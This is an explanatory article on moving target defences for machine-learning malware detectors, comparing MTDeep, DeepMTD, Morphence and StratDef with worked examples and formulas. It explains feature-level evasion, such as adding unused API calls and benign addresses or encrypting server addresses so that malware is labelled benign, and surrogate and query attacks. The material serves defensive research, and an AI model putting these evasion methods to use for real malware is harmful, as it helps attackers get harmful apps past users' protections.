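# Do moving target defences protect machine-learning malware detectors?

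## What is a moving target defence for a malware detector?

A moving target defence keeps changing the configuration of the system it protects, so that whatever an attacker learns about the system goes out of date. A machine-learning malware detector does this by changing the model that decides whether a program is malicious. It either keeps several models and varies which one it uses, or builds new models from time to time and retires the old ones. Researchers tried some of these designs on image recognition before anyone applied them to malware. Rashid and Such (2025) ran the first comparative test on malware in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, attacking four such defences using Android and Windows data. They had designed one of the four, StratDef, themselves, which is a possible source of bias where it outperforms the others.

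### How a learned detector reads a program

Older antivirus tools compare a file with signatures of known malware. A machine-learning detector learns from a large collection of labelled programs which traits tend to go with malware, so it can catch malware that nobody has catalogued yet. A step called feature extraction turns each program into a fixed-length list of ones and zeros, which the detector takes as input. Each position in the list stands for one trait and is 1 if the program has it and 0 if not.

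Android malware detectors often use the features of Drebin, a detector from 2014. These fall into eight categories, including the permissions an app requests, its API calls (requests to operating system functions) and the network addresses in its code. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) still describes this feature set as widely adopted. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) found Drebin competitive on newer apps, though less accurate than models based on API calls and perhaps hard to use in production. Rashid and Such used 58,975 features for their Drebin data, but six are enough to show how the defence works.

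In a hypothetical example, a torch app secretly sends text messages to a premium-rate number, and two models, A and B, might classify it.

| Feature | Value in the app | Weight in model A | Weight in model B | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | 1 | +2.0 | +1.5 | Nothing: the app needs it |
| Permission to vibrate | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | Add it |
| API call reading the phone's identity number | 1 | +1.0 | +2.0 | Hide it, with some risk |
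| API call setting the wallpaper | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | Add it in code that never runs |
| Address of the attacker's server | 1 | +1.5 | +1.0 | Hide it by encryption |
| Address of a popular weather service | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Add it in code that never runs |

A classifier turns the list into a verdict. Drebin's classifier is linear, and Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write it as

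f(x) = w · x + b,

where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a constant. The detector reports malware if f(x) is zero or more. Training consists of finding the weights and the constant that separate the labelled malware from the labelled benign apps by the widest margin. If b is −2.0 in model A, the torch app scores 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 2.5, and the verdict is malicious. If b is −1.5 in model B, the app scores 3.0 there, with the same verdict. Neural networks, decision trees and random forests put something more complicated in place of the weighted sum, but they can read the same list and return the same two verdicts.

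### Evasion

Evasion means getting a malicious program labelled benign while it keeps working. The altered input that achieves this is called an adversarial example. An attacker can try to fool an image classifier by shifting every pixel by an amount too small to see, but Rashid and Such (2022) point out in *StratDef* that nobody can change an API call by 0.001, because a program either makes the call or does not. Each change therefore switches a feature from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the altered features must still describe a working program that does harm.

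Demontis and colleagues explain in detail why adding a feature is usually easier than removing one. An extra permission doesn't change what the app already does, and an attacker can put an API call or a web address into a method that the app never runs. Removing a feature can disable the malicious behaviour. For example, the torch app can't send text messages without permission. An attacker can hide a network address by encrypting it and having the app decrypt it when it runs, but hiding an API call this way may add other suspicious calls, and one mistake can stop the app from working.

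Rashid and Such turned these considerations into rules for their tests. On the Android data, the attacker may add requested permissions but not remove them, and may add or remove API calls and network addresses. On the Windows data, the attacker may only add features. These rules apply to the list of numbers that represents a program (the feature space), not to the program itself (the problem space). They are therefore a minimum safeguard, and an altered list that obeys them might still be difficult to turn into a working app.

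The attacker's goal fits on one line. Let X be the original list of features, X′ the altered one, O the target detector, and check() a function that establishes what the program does. Rashid and Such write:

check(X) = check(X′); O(X) = 1; O(X′) = 0.

The program does the same thing before and after the change, but the verdict goes from 1 (malware) to 0 (benign). Adding the vibration permission, the wallpaper call and the weather address to the torch app changes model A's verdict, because together they lower the score by 3.5, leaving it at −1.0. The app keeps its most incriminating feature, the permission to send text messages.

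One way to defend a malware detector is to build a model that is harder to evade. Demontis and colleagues did this by capping the weights, so that a handful of features could not determine the classification and an attacker had to change many more. But the model stays the same, so an attacker can study it for as long as it is in service. A moving target defence tries to reduce that time by changing the detector while it is in use.

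### How attackers learn about a detector

An attacker who cannot see inside the target detector can train a surrogate model to stand in for it. The attacker has full access to the surrogate, so they can calculate which features to change to fool it.

The altered program helps the attacker only if it also evades the real detector. This is called transfer, and it happens because different models often share weaknesses, but it isn't guaranteed. The torch app with its three additions scores −1.0 on model A but 1.5 on model B, which still flags it. If the attacker also hides the call that reads the phone's identity number, the scores drop to −2.0 and −0.5, and the app passes both.

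A query attack doesn't use a surrogate. The attacker changes the program step by step, submits each version to the target detector and uses the verdict to decide whether to continue. Tiny steps are impossible here, so each step copies a feature from a benign program. Against model A, adding the vibration permission, then the wallpaper call, then the weather address returns the verdicts 1, 1 and 0.

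A black-box attacker sees only the detector's verdicts and knows roughly what kind of features it uses. To train a surrogate, this attacker first has to submit programs to the detector and record its verdicts. In a query attack, this attacker picks features at random.

A gray-box attacker also has the training data and the feature representation, perhaps through a leak or an insider, but not the models or their settings. This attacker can train surrogates without querying the detector, and in a query attack can start with the features most common in benign programs. Rashid and Such assume that neither attacker knows the detector is a moving target. Demontis and colleagues include, as a worst case, a stronger attacker who has the trained weights.

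### Where the idea comes from

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces moving targets back to the fault-tolerant computing of the 1970s, which used redundancy, such as running several versions of the same program. The idea became a research programme of its own around 2009, when it was taken up by NITRD, the US government's coordinating body for research on networking and information technology. NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research & Development Recommendations* (2010) argued that computer systems were "deterministic, homogeneous, and static", so an attacker could study them at leisure and be sure that the work would be useful later. Attacking systems that kept changing would take more effort. The aim is limited, since Cho and colleagues take it as an axiom that perfect security is impossible.

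The best-known related technique is address space randomisation, now standard in operating systems. It places a program's code and data at random locations in memory, so that an attack that relies on a known address fails (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*). But a server that runs for months after one such shuffle is a fixed target again, so a moving target defence shuffles repeatedly while the system is running.

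Designers of a moving target defence have to decide what moves, how it moves and when. In a network, what moves may be the IP addresses, port numbers or operating systems, and Cho and colleagues stress that the number of possible values must be vast, or an attacker will try them all. The defender can rearrange the existing parts at random, alternate between different implementations of the same function, or keep duplicates in reserve. These changes can happen on a schedule, in response to alarms, or both. Long intervals between changes give the attacker time to finish, while short ones use up resources and may disrupt the service.

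A moving target defence for a malware detector has the same elements. The moving part is the model. A rule picks one of several models or a training procedure makes new ones, and the change happens at every query, after a set number of queries or when the system is idle. Cho and colleagues say that with scheduled movement, information gained by the attacker "quickly expires", and defenders hope the same will happen with detectors. A surrogate would then imitate a model no longer in use, and the early answers in a query attack would come from a different model than the later ones.

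The analogy is weakest when it comes to numbers. A network can draw on an enormous range of addresses, whereas three of the defences that Rashid and Such tested ran 4, 5 and 20 models at a time. An attacker may well manage to study every model in a pool of five, though no attacker can try every address.

### Kinds of movement

Rashid and Such classify detectors by what happens when somebody submits the same program again. A static detector always returns the same verdict. That includes a detector in which many models vote, since the same models cast the same votes each time. A dynamic detector may return a different verdict at any query. A hybrid detector repeats itself until some condition triggers a change, for instance when the number of queries reaches a limit. (Cho and colleagues use "hybrid" for something else, namely movement that follows both a schedule and alarms.)

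The torch app with its three additions passes model A and fails model B. A dynamic detector that picks A or B with equal chance at every query lets the app through about half the time. A hybrid detector that uses A for 1,000 queries and then switches to B lets it through every time until the switch and never after it. These labels describe what a design can do, so a detector labelled dynamic is static in practice if its rule for choosing a model happens to choose A every time.

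Moving target defences also differ in how they vary the model in use. A switching defence chooses among a fixed pool of models, while a replacing defence builds new models during operation and discards the old ones. Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026), in *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, a review concerned with small networked devices, call these "Naive MTD" and "Full MTD" respectively. They prefer replacing defences, arguing that a capable attacker will eventually profile every model in a fixed pool, whereas renewing the pool makes those profiles useless. Among 122 papers of interest, they found only four replacing defences, and only one of those was for malware.

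The two distinctions overlap but don't always match. In the Rashid and Such tests, both dynamic defences are switching defences and both hybrid ones are replacing defences. But Ryan and colleagues also describe Sardino, an image-recognition design that renews all its models between one camera frame and the next. It is a replacing defence, yet its answers can change from one input to another, like a dynamic detector's.

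### What the promise depends on

Stolen knowledge expires only under three conditions, and the torch app can break each of them.

For the defence to work, an attack that evades one model must not also evade the others. Once the attacker has hidden the identity-number call as well, the app passes both A and B, so it no longer matters which model is used. Evans and colleagues describe the same problem in memory randomisation, where an attack that does not depend on the randomised property circumvents the defence. Replacing the models does not by itself solve the problem, because new models can have the same weaknesses as the old ones. Ryan and colleagues note that models retrained on the same data are likely to converge again, which is why Morphence, a design that replaces its models, alters the training data for each new one.

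The attacker must also take longer to learn the detector than the interval between moves. Evans and colleagues describe the hope that by the time an attacker has analysed the system and prepared an exploit, the system will have changed enough that the exploit fails. The query attack on model A needed three queries, so a detector that changes models after 1,000 queries would have moved far too late. Attacks on real detectors, which have thousands of features, need more than three queries, but only a test can show whether they need more than the interval allows.

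Finally, the schedule must stay hidden. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* that deterministic movement loses its advantage because a patient attacker will learn to predict it. They conclude that a moving target defence needs randomness. An attacker who knows that the hybrid detector always uses model A for 1,000 queries can prepare the torch app against A alone and submit it before the 1,000 queries are up.

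## How do the proposed defences move?

Rashid and Such compared the defences MTDeep, DeepMTD, Morphence and StratDef. Image-recognition researchers designed the first three to protect classifiers of handwritten digits, photographs and road signs, and at first tested them only on images. Only StratDef was originally designed for malware detectors. This affects how well the designers' own results apply to malware detection, because the attackers face different constraints. Someone attacking an image classifier is free to make tiny changes and often counts any wrong label as a success, whereas a malware author needs the detector to label the malware benign.

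### MTDeep: a weighted draw from a fixed pool

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) classifies each image with a network drawn at random from a few trained networks with different architectures. It uses three networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and six for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The networks never change, so designing the defence mainly means choosing the probability of drawing each one.

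Sengupta and colleagues choose the probability of using each network by treating the situation as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender commits to the probabilities, and the attacker picks the attack that works best against that mixture of networks. The game is Bayesian because the defender can't tell whether a given image came from an attacker, which has probability α, or from a legitimate user who wants the right answer, which has probability 1 − α. The attacker knows all the networks and, after watching the system for long enough, the probabilities too, but not which network will be drawn next.

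Let xₙ be the probability of using network n, aₙ its accuracy on ordinary images, and e(n, u) its fooling rate, meaning the percentage of images it misclassifies under attack u. The defender chooses the probabilities that maximise

α · Σ xₙ (100 − e(n, u*)) + (1 − α) · Σ xₙ aₙ,

where u* is the attacker's best response, the attack with the highest average fooling rate Σ xₙ e(n, u). The weight α stands for the intensity of attack, and it settles how much ordinary accuracy the defender gives up for security. If α is 0, the best choice is always to use the most accurate network. If α is 1, only performance under attack counts.

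In the MNIST test, for example, Sengupta and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to make one attack for each network. FGSM shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the network's error. The first three rows of the table give the fooling rates they measured, and the last two are calculated from those rates.

| Network that answers | Attack made for the convolutional network | Attack made for the multilayer perceptron | Attack made for the recurrent network |
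|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent network | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Any of the three, with equal chances | 72.1% | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Any of the three, with MTDeep's probabilities | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

A defender who always uses the convolutional network, the best single choice, faces a fooling rate of 88.4%. If the defender picks each of the three networks with equal probability, the attacker's best option is the attack designed for the perceptron, which has a fooling rate of 75.5%. For α = 1, MTDeep uses the convolutional network 27.4% of the time, the perceptron 6.1% and the recurrent network 66.5%, which makes all three attacks equally effective. This mixture lowers accuracy on ordinary digits by only about 0.3 percentage points, so it beats the convolutional network alone once roughly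 2% of the images are attacks.

Still, an attacker who succeeds seven times in ten has little to complain about. The trouble is that the attack made for the convolutional network also fools each of the other two more than 60% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues call the property that the pool lacks differential immunity, and define it as

δ = the minimum over all attacks u of (max e(n, u) − min e(n, u) + 1) / (max e(n, u) + 1),

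where the maximum and minimum run over the networks. The value is close to 1 if every attack that badly hurts one network leaves another almost untouched, and close to 0 if some strong attack hurts them all alike. The attack on the convolutional network gives (88.4 − 63.6 + 1) / 89.4, or 0.29, which is the lowest value of the three and therefore the score of the whole pool.

The ImageNet pool scored only slightly better, at 0.34. The attacks on it were universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a given network when added to almost any image. When every input was an attack, MTDeep classified 42% of the images correctly, while no single network managed more than about 22% against the pattern made for it. MTDeep gave two of the six networks a probability of zero. Sengupta and colleagues present MTDeep as an addition to other defences, and regard building pools with high differential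 immunity as an open problem.

They also combined it with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The attacker in this test had an extra, stronger attack, which they tried on only 20 images. Always using the convolutional network meant misclassifying 20% of the attacker's images at worst. Their fooling rates imply about 23% for a draw with equal chances, so careless movement was worse than none. The best mixture, roughly 60% convolutional network and 40% perceptron, would bring the rate down to about 16%. (They report about 24% for MTDeep itself in this case, which fits equal chances and looks like a slip.)

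In theory, the optimal mixture can never do worse than the best single network, because the defender could choose to use that network every time. But this guarantee covers only the attacks on the defender's list, which includes one attack per network and none built to fool several networks at once.

### DeepMTD: new networks that vote

In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) called MTDeep a weak form of moving target defence, since an attacker who knows all three or six of its networks might construct an adversarial example that misleads them all. Their own design, fMTD (which Rashid and Such call DeepMTD), uses networks that the attacker has never seen.

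DeepMTD was designed with driver-assistance cameras in mind. A manufacturer installs the same network in every car, so an attacker can buy one car, extract the network, study it for months and design stickers for road signs that fool every car that uses it. With DeepMTD, each car makes its own networks after it leaves the factory.

The car starts from the factory network, called the base model, and adds random noise to its weights. For each matrix M of weights, the noise on each weight is drawn uniformly between w · min(M) and w · max(M), where w sets the intensity. If the weights in a matrix run from −0.5 to 0.8 and w is 0.2, each weight moves by a random amount between −0.1 and +0.16. The noise damages the network, so the car retrains it on the original data until its accuracy has not improved for five rounds. Repeating this with fresh noise gives N student networks, which Song and colleagues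 call fork models. With w at 0.1, retraining took 11 or 12 rounds, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. A small on-board computer made 20 students for road signs in about 45 minutes.

All the students classify every image, and the majority decides the label. If the share of students that agree is below a threshold T, the system flags the image as a likely attack and, in one mode, asks the driver what the sign says. The default settings were N = 20, w = 0.2 and T = 1, so a single dissenting student is enough to flag an image.

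Before settling on this scheme, Song and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made against a base model fool other networks with the same architecture. The examples fooled a newly trained network 6.7% of the time on MNIST, 7.2% on German road signs and 17.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they showed the examples to 20 new networks, the networks disagreed in 51% of cases. When all 20 agreed, the attack had almost always failed. Fooled networks also tended to give different wrong labels, which split the wrong votes and let the correct label win.

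A malware detector has only two labels, which removes part of this advantage. Suppose an altered version of the torch app fools 11 of 20 students. All 11 give the same wrong label, benign, so that becomes the majority verdict. The agreement check can still help, since the other 9 label the app malicious, but only if somebody acts on the alarm. A detector that just returns the majority verdict lets the app through.

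The system replaces its student models when the computer is idle. For example, an electric car could train a new student while charging overnight and retire the oldest of its 20. Until the students are replaced, an image that evades them once will do so again.

In Song and colleagues' tests, the detection rate rose from around 50% with 3 students to more than 90% with 20. The system correctly labelled 98% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with w at 0.3, and 98% on road signs with w at 0.5. It did less well on MNIST. Students trained from scratch would have needed up to four times as much training but would have stopped nearly everything there, so retrained students evidently keep some of the base model's weaknesses.

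A sensitive alarm also goes off when nobody is attacking. It flagged more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with T at 1, and between 5% and 10% with T at 0.6. Road signs were easier, and at a setting where the driver had to identify one ordinary sign in 25, accuracy exceeded 99% and almost no attack succeeded, provided the driver never made a mistake.

These results rest on attacks against the base model or, in principle, against any network the attacker trains on the same data. Song and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. They allow the attacker to have the factory network, the training data and a full description of the method, including the distribution of the noise. The key is the set of random numbers the car drew. They call the students only a "quasi-secret" because an attacker who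 knows the base model and the method already knows a good deal about them.

### Morphence: a pool that expires

DeepMTD changes its students when time allows, which may be after an attacker has finished. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) replaces its pool of students after a fixed number of queries, called the query budget, so an attacker's own queries bring the change closer.

Morphence makes each student in up to three steps:

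1. It adds noise to the weights of a base model. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a spread set by the scale λ.
2. It retrains the student on its own altered version of the training data, for instance with all the pictures rotated or shifted. If accuracy stays too far below that of the base model, it starts again with less noise.
3. It trains some of the students on adversarial examples as well.

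A list of program features can't be rotated, so applying Morphence to malware requires another way to vary the data in the second step.

Amich and Eshete harden only p of the n students in the third step because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. When a picture arrives, every student classifies it, and Morphence returns the most confident student's answer. Amich and Eshete expected the hardened students to be the most confident about adversarial examples and the others about ordinary pictures. The selection rule is not random, so the same picture gets the same answer from the same student until the pool expires.

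The budget can't be as small as the defender likes, because training a pool takes time. Let Tₙ be the time needed to train a new pool, T_q the time to answer one query, K the number of finished pools in reserve and Q the query budget. Morphence runs out of pools unless

K · Q · T_q > Tₙ.

Suppose that training takes 10 hours, each answer takes a tenth of a second, and four pools are waiting. The smallest safe budget under constant load is then 36,000 / (4 × 0.1) = 90,000 queries. A defender who wants to move faster has to train faster or prepare more pools in advance. Amich and Eshete prepared five pools of 10 students each before their tests. They gave each pool 1,000 queries because they had 5,000 test pictures for each dataset, and did not derive that figure from the number of queries an attacker needs.

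The Morphence paper compares its defence with a single, fixed, adversarially trained model. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each classified correctly. Morphence used 10 student models, of which 5 were hardened for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, fixed model | MNIST, Morphence | CIFAR-10, fixed model | CIFAR-10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
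| FGSM on the base model | 42.4% | 71.4% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on the base model | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| Query attack (SPSA) | 59.4% | 97.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 72.8% | 74.1% | 39.3% | 40.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on a surrogate | 98.6% | 98.8% | 54.7% | 55.0% |

The most striking gains are against the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that will fool a model. But the attacker had full access only to the base model, which Morphence doesn't use to answer queries. The tiny changes that fool the base model often fail on its students, so these figures show that the attack transfers poorly, not how Morphence would withstand a direct attack on the students. The last two rows come closer to a black-box attack with a surrogate, and there Morphence beat the fixed model by less than two percentage points.

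Amich and Eshete also measured transfer within a pool. For every pair of students, they took the adversarial examples that fooled one and counted how many fooled the other, then averaged over all pairs. With four students and no adversarial training, giving each student its own altered data reduced transfer as follows:

| | Same training data | Different training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 88% | 80% |
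| MNIST, query attack | 52% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 95% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, query attack | 84% | 78% |

The method reduced transfer, but not nearly enough on CIFAR-10, where most adversarial examples that fooled one student still fooled the next. Adversarially training only some of the students reduced transfer further. The transfer rate was lowest with two of the four students adversarially trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. It rose again when all four were adversarially trained, because they then had more in common.

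Replacing the pool had similarly mixed results. Amich and Eshete ran the query attack against the first pool, then tried the successful examples on the four later pools. About 87% of them failed on MNIST, but only about 21% failed on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is probably the better guide to harder problems, because MNIST is a very easy task on which the undefended model was 99.7% accurate.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) keeps the pools and budget of the original Morphence but changes how a student is chosen. Confidence had proved an unreliable basis for that choice. On CIFAR-10, the original Morphence sent only 42% of FGSM examples to hardened students, and almost none of the examples made by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step many times. Its accuracy under PGD was about 10%, compared with 14.5% for a fixed model with adversarial training.

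Morphence-2.0 puts a filter in front of the students. The filter measures how far an input lies from the training data, adjusting for how widely the data spread in each direction. Inputs beyond a threshold go to the most confident hardened student, and the rest go to the most confident ordinary one. The defender sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances of known harmless inputs. At the 95th percentile, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.3% without an attack and 28.2% under PGD. Moving to the 90th percentile raised accuracy under PGD to 52.0% but lowered accuracy without an attack to 79.4%, because the filter misrouted more ordinary pictures. The gains came from better sorting of inputs. Renewing the pool disrupted attackers no more than before, as Amich and colleagues report the same failure rates for repeated examples, 87% and 21%.

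### StratDef: choosing the pool as well as the odds

StratDef returns to MTDeep's method of drawing one model per query from a fixed pool. Rashid and Such argued that earlier designers had paid too little attention to which models go into the pool. MTDeep used the networks already available, while DeepMTD and Morphence each derive all their student models from one base model. StratDef starts with a large set of candidate decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. Some are ordinary models, and others already have their own defences, including the classifier with capped weights that Demontis and colleagues proposed and models with different amounts of adversarial training.

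The defender first simulates attacks and tests every candidate against them. Rashid and Such distinguished several types of attacker, from weak to strong, and eleven levels of attack intensity. The intensity α is the share of adversarial examples among the inputs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the remaining inputs are equal numbers of benign programs and unaltered malware. Each candidate receives a score for each combination of attacker and intensity:

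S = accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate.

F1 combines the share of malware that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malicious program a higher malware score than a randomly chosen benign one. The false negative rate is the share of malware that the model misses. A perfect model scores 3, and one with an accuracy of 0.90, an F1 of 0.89, an AUC of 0.95, a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.15 scores 2.54. The defender can change the formula, such as by giving more weight to false positives if users complain about blocked apps.

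Two methods turn scores into a pool. "Best" takes the highest-scoring candidates at each intensity, five in the tests, even if they all belong to the same family. "Variety" takes the top candidate from each family, on the theory that a decision tree and a neural network are less likely to share a weakness.

The defender then sets the probability of using each model in the pool. Rashid and Such tried three methods for this. One, the game-theoretic method, solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game like the one in MTDeep. It adjusts the attacker's reward to account for how many adversarial examples an attack produces, since an attack that seldom yields a valid malware sample is less dangerous than one would expect from its evasion rate. Another, the uniform method, gives every model the same chance and served as a baseline.

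The ranked method sorts the models by score, gives the lowest rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on, and sets the probability of each model to its rank divided by the sum of all ranks. Suppose three models score 1.9, 2.3 and 2.4:

| Model | Score | Rank | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B | 2.3 | 2 | 2/6 |
| C | 2.4 | 3 | 3/6 |

The altered torch app gets through in one query out of six on average if it fools only A, and in three out of six if it fools only C. The size of the gaps between scores makes no difference, so C is used half the time even though it is barely better than B. Every model in the selection has some chance of being used, whereas the game-theoretic method can leave most of the pool unused.

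Once deployed, StratDef uses these probabilities to choose a model at random for each query. A defender with information about current threats can pick the strategy that matches the type of attacker and the attack intensity. Without such information, StratDef uses the strategy for the strongest attacker at the highest intensity.

For the main test, Rashid and Such simulated a gray-box attacker who trained four surrogate models and attacked them with eleven methods, producing 4,608 adversarial examples for Android and 5,640 for Windows. Against the strong attacker at full intensity, when every input was an adversarial example, the most successful version of StratDef recognised 52.6% as malware on Android and 100% on Windows. The highest average accuracy over all intensities was 72.7% on Android and 96.2% on Windows. Rashid and Such attribute the gap between the platforms to their stricter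 rules for altering Windows programs.

On Android, an undefended neural network recognised 7% of the same examples, and an undefended support vector machine recognised 2%. A majority vote among StratDef's models reached at most 30%, which suggests that choosing one model can work better than consulting all of them when most are weak. The closest competitors were single models with a lot of adversarial training, which reached more than 50% on Android and 90% on Windows. Rashid and Such acknowledge that StratDef sometimes only matches these models, but they still see an advantage in its systematic choice of models and in its being harder to imitate.

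Variety did slightly better than Best, and the game-theoretic method did slightly better than the ranked one. Both methods clearly beat uniform chances. Rashid and Such describe a trade-off behind these results. A larger pool makes it harder for an attacker to find out what the defence consists of, but it also raises the chance that a query reaches a model the attacker can fool. Adding models helps only if they fail on different inputs.

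Rashid and Such evaluated StratDef on the same simulated attacker datasets they used to work out its strategies, which favours StratDef because its strategies were designed for that kind of attack. They also ran a black-box attack for which it had no prepared strategy. The attacker trained a surrogate model on StratDef's predictions, and the resulting examples evaded StratDef at most 19% of the time on Android, less than for the other defences compared. The rate was generally low on Windows too, though one of the decision trees in the pool was easy to fool.

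### What each design has to hide

Each defence depends on keeping something from the attacker, but some need more secrecy than others. MTDeep needs the least, since an attacker may know everything except which model will be drawn next. DeepMTD can withstand the theft of its base model, but not of its student models. Amich and Eshete concede that an attacker who guesses the size of Morphence's pool may be able to work out which student model answers which queries. Renewing the pool is meant to make that knowledge useless, but an attacker who also knew the query budget could plan to finish before the renewal. Rashid and Such tested StratDef only against attackers who knew neither its models nor its settings.

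| Defence | What moves | How it reaches a verdict | When it changes | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | The choice among 3 or 6 fixed networks | One network answers, drawn with probabilities from a game | At every query | The outcome of each draw |
| DeepMTD | The weights of 20 student networks | All students vote, and disagreement raises an alarm | When the system is idle | The random noise, and so the students' weights |
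| Morphence | A pool of 10 students | The most confident student answers | When the query budget runs out (1,000 in the tests) | The students' weights, the pool size and the query budget |
| StratDef | The choice among selected models from several families | One model answers, drawn with game-theoretic, ranked or uniform probabilities | At every query | The outcome of each draw, the models in the pool and their probabilities |

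## When can changing the target help in principle?

Evans and colleagues worked out how much changing the target helps against different kinds of attack on ordinary software, and much of their reasoning also applies to malware detectors.

### What new keys add

In this model, the defender transforms a program using a random secret key, such as the position of a library in memory. The attacker knows a flaw in the program but needs the key, or part of it, to exploit that flaw. A moving target defence keeps replacing the key.

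Changing the keys doesn't help against some attacks. An attacker who inserts database commands through a web form doesn't need to know where the server's code is in memory. New keys also fail against an attacker who tricks the program into applying the key to the malicious input, because the program always has the current key.

Changing the key helps a little against guessing. Suppose there are N equally likely keys and the attacker tries one at a time. If the key stays the same, the attacker can cross off every wrong guess. The right key is equally likely to be anywhere on the attacker's list, so the average number of guesses is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, or about N/2. If the key changes after every guess, a wrong guess rules nothing out. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/N, and the attacker needs N guesses on average. Even changing the key after every guess therefore only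 doubles the expected time. Evans and colleagues cite an attack on a web server whose library could be in only 65,536 places, which took 216 seconds on average. Moving the library after every guess would raise that average to about seven minutes.

If a single probe reveals the whole key, the attacker can attack almost immediately. The defender would have to change keys within about two network round trips, which takes too many resources for most services.

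### Attacks that need many probes

Changing the target helps most against attackers who need a long series of successful probes. Evans and colleagues consider an attacker who guesses a key one fragment at a time and can tell when a guess is right. The key has b fragments, each with s possible values, so for a four-byte key b is 4 and s is 256. Guessing the whole key at once could take 256⁴ attempts, or about 4.3 billion, but guessing it byte by byte takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes and 514 on average.

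To see what movement does to this attack, let c(L) be the number of keys that take exactly L probes to find. Each fragment takes between 1 and s probes, so c(L) is the number of ways to write L as an ordered sum of b whole numbers in that range:

c(L) = Σ (−1)ᵗ · C(b, t) · C(L − ts − 1, b − 1), summed over t from 0 to b.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if n is smaller than k. There are s choices for each of the b fragments, so there are sᵇ keys in all, each equally likely. The probability that the attack takes exactly L probes is therefore

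p(L) = c(L) / sᵇ,

and the probability that it takes L probes or fewer, P(L), is the sum of these values from b up to L.

If the defender changes the key after every m probes, the attacker has to start again each time. Each round succeeds with probability P(m), so the probability of success within j rounds is

M(jm) = 1 − (1 − P(m))ʲ.

With m = 100, for example, an attacker can find 3,921,225 of the 4.3 billion keys within one round, so P(100) is about 0.09%. After ten rounds, the probability of success is only 0.9%. The table applies the formula to the intervals that Evans and colleagues chose.

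| Key changes after | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Probes needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | About 700 |
| 100 probes | 0.9% | About 250,000 |
| 50 probes | 0.1% | About 2.1 million |
| 25 probes | 0.01% | About 20 million |
| 4 probes | 0.000006% | About 40 billion |

The result depends heavily on the interval between key changes. (Evans and colleagues say it varies by six orders of magnitude between intervals of 100 probes and 4, but the formula gives about five.) They consider intervals of 50 and 100 ineffective, because a persistent attacker soon has more than a 90% chance of success. Changing the key every 4 or 25 messages would seem to add too much overhead, although they report that one system changed its keys every tenth of a second and ran only 14% slower. The defender could also change keys after a suspicious event, such as a crash, but a skilled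 attacker might find a probe that doesn't cause one.

Attackers may learn gradually, without ever being sure of a fragment. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) models this by giving each probe a success probability of 1 − e^(−a(r + 1)), where r is the number of earlier probes and a sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.01, the first probe has a 1% chance of success and the tenth has a 9.5% chance. Over ten probes without a reset, the attacker has a 42% chance of at least one success. If the defender resets the system after five probes and this erases everything the attacker has learned, the chance falls to 26%. Resetting it after every probe lowers the chance to 9.5%.

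### From keys to models

A query attack on a malware detector resembles the byte-by-byte attack, since each verdict helps the attacker choose the next change. But unlike a new key, which is unrelated to the old one, new models can share the old ones' weaknesses, as Morphence's did on CIFAR-10. An attacker facing a new pool therefore keeps part of what they have learned, so the formula for M(jm) overstates how effective movement is.

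A simple calculation shows what happens when an attacker already has a promising sample and submits it again and again to a switching defence. Let pᵢ be the probability that model i answers. The sample gets through a single query with probability q, the sum of pᵢ over all the models it fools. If the defence makes a fresh draw each time, the probability of getting through at least once in k tries is

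1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

Suppose the pool has five equally likely models and the sample fools one of them. Then q, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 0.2. After ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A sample that fools two of the five has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. If it fools all five, q is 1 and changing models doesn't help.

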